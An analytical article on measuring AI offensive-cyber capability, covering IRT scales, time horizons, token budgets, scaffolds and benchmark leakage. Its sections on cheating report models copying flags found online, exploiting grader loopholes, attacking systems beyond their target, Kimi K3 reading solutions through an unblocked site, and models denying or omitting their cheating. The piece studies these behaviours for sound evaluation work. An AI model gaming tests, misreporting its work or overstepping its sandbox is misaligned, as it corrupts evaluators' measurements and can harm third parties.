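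The assumed ceiling matters much less when scores are far below it. On ExploitGym, lowering it from 65% to 50% raises the ratio of Mythos Preview's odds to GPT-5.5's only from 1.42 to 1.47. Ho and colleagues' method also fits scores rather than odds, so results near a ceiling should affect the index less than the CyberGym arithmetic implies.

The index also mixes scoring rules. Most of its benchmarks use pass@1, but one uses pass@8, another pass@12 and another pass@16. If a benchmark applies the same rule to every model, the fit can treat a generous rule mostly as an easier benchmark. But generous rules also push scores closer to the ceiling. SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's set of 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), counts a success in any of eight attempts, and Mythos Preview exploited every contract tested. Epoch AI names SCONE-Bench as one of the main sources of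 the model's jump, so part of that jump comes from a maximum score.

Missing results probably also lowered Mythos Preview's score. Epoch AI couldn't include the model's success on AISI's "Cooling Tower" range because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. Epoch AI enters AISI's CTF tasks as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level, which may give them more influence than a single entry would.

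Combined scales may also favour the newest models. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because most models do badly on them and very low scores carry little information. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could then be rated too highly, which could hide a plateau. When they used their scale to look for sudden accelerations in simulated data that contained none, they got a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's lead differently, as a distance from a trend line, but one or two models above a line are still weak evidence of a lasting change of pace.

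### Time horizons

A time horizon replaces the estimated difficulty of a task with the time a human expert needs for it. AISI reports the cyber task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimates this length at 16 minutes of expert time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task, for tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite.

METR, a research non-profit, makes similar estimates for software engineering. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula it uses for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t:

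p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

This is the IRT curve again, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability. The model has a 50% chance of solving a task of length h, and β controls how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons.

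In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Leaving out any one model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single model.

Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of about 4.2 months from METR's software results. These studies measure somewhat different things, but none suggests that the best models were levelling off.

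Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above AISI's trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, getting from 16 minutes to 12 hours would take more than two years. Sonnet 4.5 came out in autumn 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's longest tasks every time. It is unclear how far above the trend Mythos Preview went, because the suite's longest task takes 12 hours and only six tasks, out of 95 according to Digital Watch, take eight hours or more. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, with only a few timings for the six longest.

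The axis on AISI's chart of these results extends to four days, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anything beyond 12 hours is extrapolation. To estimate where a model's success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks that it sometimes fails, and Mythos Preview did not fail any of the long ones.

METR ran into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its central estimate of the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. This shortage also made the estimate sensitive to small choices. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut it to about 7 hours, mostly because of five research tasks on which the model did well. For most other models, the same exclusion changed the estimate by 5–10%.

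Results on very short tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR's analyst replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

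Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the newest models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and often raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Any error is therefore likely to be an overestimate at 50% and an underestimate at 80%. If the same holds for AISI's suite, its 80% horizons are more likely to understate recent progress than to exaggerate it. But AISI's tasks and models are different, and nobody has published the same checks for them.

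*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that once analysts assume a logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on the exponential trend. This is a fair warning about suites with few long tasks, where one success can add hours to the estimate. But the curve can't produce growth by itself, because horizons would stop rising if new models stopped solving more tasks.

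A harder suite can also change the measured pace of progress. When METR updated its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is just inside the old margin of error, so the drop may be noise, but it is also what we would expect if the old suite had been holding down the newest models' scores. Even the updated suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail.

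### Does a token limit restore the comparison?

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges but keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for time horizons. It says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The limit and a simple scaffold lower scores enough that they can differ, and using the same limit for every model keeps results comparable over time.

The comparison is valid only for what models can do with 2.5 million tokens. A model can do better by becoming more skilled or by using fewer tokens on tasks it could already do. For example, GPT-5.5 could do all of AISI's six longest tasks without the token limit, so it fell short of Mythos Preview only because it needed more tokens.

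The limit can bias a trend in either direction. Newer models gain more from larger budgets, so a fixed limit lowers their measured horizons more and could contribute to a false plateau. If new models could eventually solve only the same tasks as older ones but needed smaller budgets to do so, their horizons would still rise, which could hide a plateau. Reporting results at several budgets would help distinguish these cases.

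The limit only moved the point at which scores saturate, and Mythos Preview reached it anyway. AISI could spread out the scores by lowering the limit again and retesting the older models, but the results would depend more and more on how efficiently the models work. Harder tasks are a better way to judge what a well-funded attacker could do. AISI has been building them, along with networks that have active defences.

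### Differences that no task can reveal

If a model solves every task in the pool, the IRT formula gives no finite ability estimate, because a higher value always fits the results slightly better. Analysts get a finite number by adding a penalty or a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. The rating of a model at the very top then depends partly on how strong they made the penalty or prior.

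Models with very different abilities can get the same perfect score. On a test of 41 tasks, the size of ExploitBench, a model with a 93% chance of solving each task would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. A model with a 99.99% chance would almost always get one. The second model's odds of solving a task are about 750 times the first's, a gap of 1,150 points on CAISI's scale, but if both got perfect scores, an evaluator couldn't tell them apart.

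AISI's Zero Energy range separated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show which of the two Astra models is better. Combining it with easier tests such as "The Last Ones" or Cybench wouldn't help, because both Astra models would do almost perfectly on those too. The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale, as with Irregular's Elite challenges.

A pool of tests can also fail to cover a skill altogether. Epoch AI's cyber index has no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so if a model got much better at only that, its score might hardly change.

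## How much do published solutions and test loopholes inflate scores?

Combined scales and time horizons, like plain averages, treat every solved task as evidence of skill. But a model can pass a task without the skill if it was trained on a published solution, finds one during the test, or satisfies the scoring rule without doing what the task was meant to require.

Whether this hides differences between models or exaggerates them depends on who benefits. Suppose a model would solve a share p of the tasks honestly, and also has the answers to a share c of them, picked at random. Answers help only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail, so its score is

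p + c(1 − p)

If 20% of the answers have leaked to every model, a trailing model that would have scored 20% gets 36%, and a frontier model that would have scored 80% gets 84%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 48. An equal leak always shrinks the gap by the leaked share in this formula, which pushes results towards a false plateau, but a 20% leak can't make two such different models look level.

The distortion is larger when the leaked tasks are fairly easy. If the frontier model could already solve all of them and the trailing model could solve none, the trailing model's score would rise from 20% to 40% while the frontier model's score stayed at 80%.

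A leak that reaches only one model can instead create a false difference between models. Suppose two equally good models would both score 50%, but only the newer one has the answers to 20% of the tasks. It scores 60%, so a chart shows progress where there was none, which could hide a plateau. Newer models are more likely to have the answers because their training data runs to a later date and they are better at searching the web. But a trailing model's score could be inflated more if its developer was less careful about removing test answers from the training data.

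### Solutions in the training data

Outsiders can't inspect most models' training data, so the evidence about whether it contains published solutions is indirect. One approach is to give a model a writeup and measure how much it helps. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, assembled 658 CTF tasks and found matching writeups for 150. For each of those 150 tasks, they added a writeup with the flag removed to the model's instructions and told the model to use it as inspiration.

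| Model | Solved without writeups | Solved with writeups | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 10.2 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 6.7 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 3.5 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 8.6 | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 7.1 | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 8.2 | 64% |

The study's headline figure, a relative gain of up to 64%, is for the weakest model. The strongest model gained the most points, so its lead over the weakest grew slightly, from 23 points to 25. The ratio between their odds of success shrank, from 3.8 to 3.2. By either measure, the weakest model did not catch up when given the writeups. A model still has to carry out the solution that a leaked writeup explains, whereas using a leaked flag takes no skill.

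These percentages understate how much a writeup helps, because most of the tasks had none. On average, the models solved 168 tasks without writeups and 217 with them. Nearly all of the extra 49 must have come from the 150 tasks that had a writeup, so the models solved about a third of those tasks only with the writeup's help.

None of this shows how much leakage there is in published scores. Zhuo and colleagues gave the model the writeup directly. A model trained once on the same page may retain almost none of it, or it may retain the flag, which the researchers had removed. Discounting a published score by 64%, or by any other figure from this experiment, would therefore be a mistake.

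The same study shows that a weaker model can nearly match a stronger one on an easy test without leaked answers. Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 486 successful runs, after removing tasks that also appeared in the tests. Its score on a high-school-level set rose from 60% to 83.5%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 85.7%. On Cybench it rose from 5% to 17.5%, still well below Claude's 25%. The model did get better at CTF tasks, but the experiment didn't test whether it got better at attacking real software.

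Another way to look for leaks is to compare old tasks with new ones. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in live hacking competitions, whose tasks had no published solutions yet. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds, across five competitions from 2025. The agents shared an account because entering each one as a separate team would have distorted the public rankings. To keep agents from seeing which tasks the others had solved, the researchers put a program between them and the competition. It kept a private record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for each task.

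The agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a public set drawn from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. On both sets they had three attempts per task, at about $3 each. GPT-4.1 scored 7.1% on live tasks and 16.9% on old ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.2% and 15.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.1% and 11.4%.

Either leaked answers or easier tasks would produce this pattern. The competitions had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but each rating covers a whole event, so it is only a crude guide to how hard the individual tasks were. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

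All three models' scores rose by a similar factor and their ranking stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between models. But the evidence is limited. The percentages imply about 176 live tasks, of which each combination of model and scaffold solved between 9 and 17. The three models also date from 2024 and 2025 and were fairly close in ability, so the experiment can't show how old tasks affect a comparison between a frontier model and a much weaker one.

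Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the old tasks, and solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They took this as a sign that many of the original successes relied on remembered solutions. I put little weight on this result because a model can't reliably set aside what it knows, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

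### Did memory produce GPT-6 Astra's lead?

Recall usually leaves no visible trace, but OpenAI found an example when testing GPT-6 Astra. On one ExploitBench task, the model failed to build a working attack from the flaw described in its instructions. It then recalled a different published flaw in the same browser engine and used that instead.

Evidence like this led OpenAI to build its test of 20 recent browser flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on the newer test, but the two tests score attempts differently, so the drop doesn't measure leakage. ExploitBench gave full marks for one success in five attempts, while the newer test's score is based on how often the model managed to run its own code. OpenAI says the newer test's targets also include official releases of Chrome.

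GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was still large on flaws too recent for the training data. If the lead came mostly from memory, it should have shrunk on those flaws. Two other tests with little scope for leaked answers also suggest that memory doesn't explain most of the lead.

| Test | Why leaked answers are unlikely | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 recent browser flaws | Disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits | 39% |
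| SRE-Bench | Built from 19 privately developed programs | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | All but one of the flaws were unknown to the public | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how a program functions without its source code, and the scores are for a single attempt. In Sandbox Bench, it must break software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI ran all three tests itself, and two of them are small. But Irregular, an outside company, also found large gains on real products, in tests it ran without public internet access. Leaked answers may well have raised GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score, but they can't plausibly explain most of its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

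During the test on recent flaws, GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws. A strict grader might reject these solutions because they depart from the task. That would understate the model's ability, since finding a new flaw is usually harder than exploiting a known one. A grader that only checks whether the model used the intended flaw would also treat these solutions the same as recalling an old flaw, which is much weaker evidence of skill.

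### Solutions found during the test

A model with internet access can search for a writeup instead of remembering one. Lee and colleagues gave one of their scaffolds a search tool and told it to start each task with a web search. The scaffold's success rate on the old NYU tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models.

The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from a public source, and in the other eight it followed a writeup. If most of these cases led to a solve, they account for nearly all of the increase. Searching would probably raise scores less in most other evaluations, since these tasks were up to eight years old, solutions were plentiful, and the agent had instructions to search.

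CAISI found far fewer cases when it reviewed the logs of its own earlier tests. It built an AI tool to flag suspicious runs and had people check the successful cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 had solved three tasks using online solutions, and o3 had solved one. CAISI found no other model that had done this, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Every model had tried to guess at least one flag from the wording of a task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but the guesses never worked.

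Three tainted solves out of 40 would add 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if it had one attempt per task and would otherwise have failed all three. CAISI gave models varying numbers of attempts, and with five per task, three tainted solves would add only 1.5 points. The two models with tainted solves were among the more capable ones, and GPT-5 had more than its predecessor. This is consistent with better search inflating newer models' scores, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

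At the time, CAISI's instructions for Cybench didn't forbid models from looking up flags or walkthroughs, so models that did this weren't necessarily breaking a rule. Their solves were still misleading because they may not have required the ability the evaluator wanted to test.

AISI has since measured how often newer models try to cheat when there are rules against it. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes as a shortcut to the goal. Besides looking up answers, this includes attacking systems other than the target and probing the testing software for the solution.

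All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some of their runs. According to The Decoder, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be chance, but the difference between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's probably isn't. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

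These are rates of attempted cheating, and cheating should affect AISI's published scores little, if at all. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no model has cheated successfully in those results. The rates are more useful as a warning about scores from evaluators who don't check for cheating.

If nobody had screened the runs, and every attempt had succeeded on a task the model would otherwise have failed, GPT-5.4 would have gained 14 points and Mythos Preview 8. The weaker model would have gained more, making a false plateau more likely. The extra 6 points would not hide a large difference in ability, but they could easily reverse a close result. For example, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by less than 3 points on AISI's expert tasks.

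Trailing models can also find answers online. In August 2026, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, had done so in one of the company's tests, separate from the assessment by AISI and CAISI. According to Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), the test environment blocked most websites but not GitHub, a code-sharing site that held the benchmark's solutions. The model read them instead of solving the task. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) stresses that the model did not have to hack anything to reach GitHub.

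A single case can't show how often this happens, but it weakens the assumption that better search will always favour frontier models. Looking up an answer on a well-known website takes much less ability than solving a hard hacking task. Once a trailing model can do it, further improvements in search may add little, and the trailing model gains more from looking up answers because it fails more tasks without them.

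### Passing without doing the task

A grading program usually checks whether a certain effect has occurred, and a model may be able to cause that effect without the intended attack. For example, the graders in CVE-Bench, the set of attacks on web applications, check for signs of a successful attack. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two weaknesses in these checks that let agents pass without a valid attack.

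After Zhu and colleagues fixed one check, which affected three tasks, agents' success rates fell by up to 10%. Fixing another check, which affected nine tasks, reduced them by up to 32.5%. These are the largest falls for any agent, so the typical effect was smaller. The researchers don't specify whether they mean percentage points or relative falls. With the second fix, an agent that scored 40% would drop to 7.5% if they mean percentage points, but to 27% if they mean a relative fall.

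Simple loopholes tend to help weak models most. An agent based on GPT-4o, which Zhu and colleagues describe as relatively poor at reasoning, consistently passed one of the more complex tasks by using a loophole instead of solving it. A strong model could have solved the same task, in which case the loophole would not have raised its score. If both models pass, the task can't show a difference in their ability, just as if it had been too easy.

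CAISI found the same problem when it reviewed logs from its own version of CVE-Bench, which has 15 tasks, some of them private. GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 all produced the required effect at least once without using the intended flaw. At least three tasks had loopholes that several models found. Those three tasks make up 20% of the test, so if two models used the loopholes every time, the measured gap between them would be about a fifth smaller than on a test without such tasks.

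Keeping the tasks private protects against writeups, but it would not have prevented this, because a model can find a loophole by experimenting with the target. Zhu and colleagues also changed CVE-Bench to generate new secret values for each run. This stops a model from repeating a memorised value, but it may still remember how to carry out the attack.

Cheating can have a much larger effect when a result depends on a few difficult tasks. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to The Decoder, the model's time horizon was either 11 or 270 hours, a roughly 25-fold difference, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

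The estimate was so unstable partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed successes can change it a lot. These were not hacking tasks, but AISI's cyber time horizons also depend on a handful of long tasks. Careful screening therefore matters more for a time horizon than for an average over hundreds of short tasks.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

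If cheating rose steadily with ability, unscreened scores would exaggerate progress and could hide a plateau. The evidence for such a rise is mixed. CAISI's *Background* to its log review cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no such trend in its cyber tests.

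OpenAI's results suggest that its newer model is much less likely to attack systems outside its assigned target. OpenAI set very hard or impossible hacking tasks in which the model could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of runs without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had strengthened its training against such behaviour after an earlier incident in which its agents compromised another company's systems. It also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so GPT-6 Astra may still attack surrounding systems in other settings.

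Impossible tasks exaggerate the rate of cheating because cheating is the only way to pass them. They still show that a model's tendency to cheat can change independently of its hacking ability. If an evaluator compared these two models without screening for cheating, the older one would be more likely to receive undeserved credit, and the improvement between them would look smaller than it was.

### How much cheating goes unnoticed?

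CAISI says that successful cheating seems relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts are much more common. AISI knows of no successful cases in its published results. These findings suggest that looked-up answers and loopholes don't explain most of the apparent progress in hacking, but the findings depend on how well the evaluators can detect cheating.

Both organisations acknowledge they may miss cases. AISI tested its AI monitor against examples people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's rates as lower bounds. If the monitor caught only half of all attempts, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 28% instead of 14%.

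Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace checking what it did. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for the actions in question, because it decides when to reason at length. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

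Transcripts of the model's actions are better evidence, because a model has to issue a command to read a solution online, and the transcript records that command. Evaluators who only want to protect a score can focus on successful runs, since a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its AI reviewers became much more reliable once they could compare the transcript with the intended solution. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewers, because each one sometimes makes mistakes.

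So the low counts are fairly good evidence that models rarely looked up answers, at least in the tests that CAISI and AISI examined. They are weaker evidence about subtle loopholes, because a reviewer has to recognise that an apparently valid attack bypassed the intended problem. They provide almost no evidence about memorised solutions, because a model that remembers a solution may carry out the right steps and produce a transcript that looks like a skilled hacker's.

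The older findings may also be out of date. CAISI's review covers models up to GPT-5, and models have since become much better at using tools for long periods. Published scores from evaluators who don't describe any screening deserve more caution than AISI's, especially if the tasks are public and the model had web access.

### Should the models have internet access?

Disconnecting models from the internet is the simplest way to stop them from looking up answers. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym offline and uses an AI judge to check that each attack relied on the intended flaw. But real attackers have internet access, so an offline test may underestimate how much a model could help them.

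Most of the internet use in CAISI's tests was legitimate. Models mainly went online to install software, and on hacking tasks they also consulted documentation and specialised reference sites. Lee and colleagues argue that human competitors do the same, often starting with a search for similar weaknesses and known techniques. In one run, their agent used general reference pages and then solved the task itself, but the version without web access solved it too.

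It is hard to decide which information would be available in a real attack. Someone who wants to exploit an old, well-known flaw may be able to download a working attack, so a model that finds one is useful to them. But someone breaking into a company's network would not have a published solution like the writeup of a competition puzzle. CAISI therefore tries to block only help that a realistic attacker would not have. It runs coding tests fully offline but lets models in cyber tests install software and visit approved websites.

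The Kimi K3 case shows that approved websites still need checking. A site needed for ordinary work can also contain the benchmark's answers. The right list of approved sites may differ between benchmarks, and it can become outdated when someone posts a new solution.

Internet access also puts people outside the test at risk. CyberScoop reports that a model AISI was testing interfered with public software projects. AISI said it had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests, and had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations.

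Restricting internet access for safety reasons can also disrupt a trend in scores. If a new model is tested offline and its predecessor was tested online, the new model may score lower because it can't install a tool or look up a manual, which could produce a false plateau. But the predecessor may have found answers online, in which case its score was too high and the new one is more accurate. The only way to separate these effects from a change in ability is to rerun the older model under the new rules.

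Testing models offline may also change which ones do well. A model that can't consult documentation has to rely on what it learned in training, which probably favours large, recent models. With internet access, a smaller model could search for some of the knowledge it lacks. None of these studies measured how much legitimate searching changes the gap between frontier and trailing models.

Fresh tasks avoid much of the dilemma because the model can use the internet without finding a published answer. Live competitions supply them regularly. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online events in the first eight months of 2025. But evaluators can't repeat a live event, so a model released a month later has to be tested on different tasks of uncertain difficulty. Private tasks and newly disclosed flaws are easier to reuse, but only for a while. OpenAI's 20 flaws from summer 2026 were too new to be in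 GPT-6 Astra's training data, but future models' training data may well include them.

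## How much does a score depend on the compute and tools a model is given?

A model that has the skill to solve a fresh, well-graded task can still fail it because it lacks the right tools or runs out of tokens. If two models get different tools or token budgets, part of the gap between their scores comes from that difference. Comparing them on an identical set-up can also mislead, if one model could have done much more with better tools or a larger budget.

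### Early evidence from 2024

Two projects from 2024 used models that are now long out of date, but they are still useful because the researchers could change the set-up while keeping the model the same.

Every language model did badly on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of security tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Models were shown a whole program and had to give an input that would break it, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first. Glazunov and Brand's system, Project Naptime, let models browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and check their results, for up to 16 steps per attempt.

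The best score on tests of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, rose from 0.05 with one attempt in the old set-up to 1.00 with up to 20 attempts in the new one. The table separates the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts.

| Model | Old set-up, 1 attempt | Old set-up, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
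| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score much more than extra attempts did. In the old set-up, it was level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which looks like a plateau between two generations of models. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21.

Poor elicitation can also exaggerate the gap between two models. The original instructions left out the need to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.99 without the hint, so the missing sentence accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gap.

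On a second group of tests, which covered more complex memory errors, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended and much easier solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, still well above the 0.32 it got with 20 attempts without Naptime.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level CTF tasks. Earlier reported scores were 29% from Google DeepMind, 40% from the benchmark's creators, and 72% from a team that used specially built interactive tools. The researchers, at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, used simple methods: the model reasoned before each command, had common security software installed, and got 30 turns and five attempts per task.

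These percentages have different denominators. Palisade solved 81 of 85 tasks after leaving out 15, most of which needed websites that were no longer available. DeepMind solved 24 of 81, and the other two teams counted all 100. The interactive-tools team solved 72, and would have scored 85% on Palisade's version if none of those 72 were among the 15 left out. DeepMind also tested a different model, Gemini 1.0, so the rise from 29% to 95% isn't only due to elicitation.

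Palisade's own runs with GPT-4o give a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in a basic scaffold with ten attempts at each, and 79 in the improved scaffold with only five. The headline result of 81 used a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning. The older GPT-4 had solved 53 tasks in the basic scaffold, so anyone who relied on that scaffold would have thought OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking.

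Some of the flags may have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks seem very easy. Memorised flags would have helped GPT-4o in both scaffolds, so they probably don't explain most of the jump.

Naptime later became Big Sleep, which looks for flaws in real software. Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes Big Sleep's developers on finding a flaw in a widely used open-source project. InterCode-CTF is too easy for today's best models, but researchers still use it to test small models that run on ordinary computers, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

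### Do scaffolds still matter?

Scaffolds can still make a large difference, at least for mid-range models. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. It solved 15 tasks in each of the two best scaffolds, 10 in each of two others and 7 in the worst. Going from 7 to 15 roughly triples the odds of success. That is about 200 points on CAISI's scale, or a little under half of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

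This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the worst scaffold also stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns. The model processed about six times as much text in one of the two best scaffolds as in the worst, but only about twice as much in the other, so the extra text can't be the whole explanation. The results come from a single run per task, so luck could explain some of the difference between 10 and 15. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the security company behind the model.

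Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-range model because a frontier model would have solved the easier tasks in any scaffold, hiding the differences between scaffolds. Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter for frontier models. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for attacking test networks, cites reports that frontier models do well with very simple scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used general assistant tasks rather than hacking, found that the scaffold's effect didn't reliably shrink as models improved, and that among Anthropic's models it grew on the harder tasks.

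These findings are compatible, since a simple scaffold may be enough for a strong score on most tasks but still hold a model back on the hardest ones. If the same is true of hacking, testing every model in one simple scaffold would underrate the best models most and make a false plateau more likely.

Using one scaffold for every model may therefore be unfair. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with the same scaffold on 50 CTF tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, although an AI judge rated Pro's work higher on average. Flash may be better at these tasks, the scaffold may suit it better, or it may have been lucky. Running both models in a second scaffold would help show which explanation is right.

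A score can depend even on the code that extracts the model's answer. *CT0* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose Cybench result rose from 4 out of 171 to 9 out of 171 when the researchers changed the rule for extracting its final answer from the same transcripts.

Scaffolds also improve over time, which makes trends harder to interpret. Irregular's scaffolds changed along with the models while scores on its hard tasks rose from near zero to roughly 60%. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If the older models would have scored 20% in the newest scaffold, about a third of the apparent progress would be due to better scaffolds rather than better models.

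### What larger budgets reveal

Evaluators used to have a good reason to stop their tests early, because older models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, and a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that larger budgets do improve recent models' results.

AISI and Irregular each tested frontier models released through November 2025 on a selection of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. No model could fit that much text in its context window, so AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier parts of each run, and Irregular did something similar.

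Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allow.

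If each doubling adds g points, a model that scores S₀ with a budget of B₀ tokens will score

S = S₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

with a budget of B. AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. The first 48 million extra tokens raise the score by 25 points, but another 48 million would add only about 5 more.

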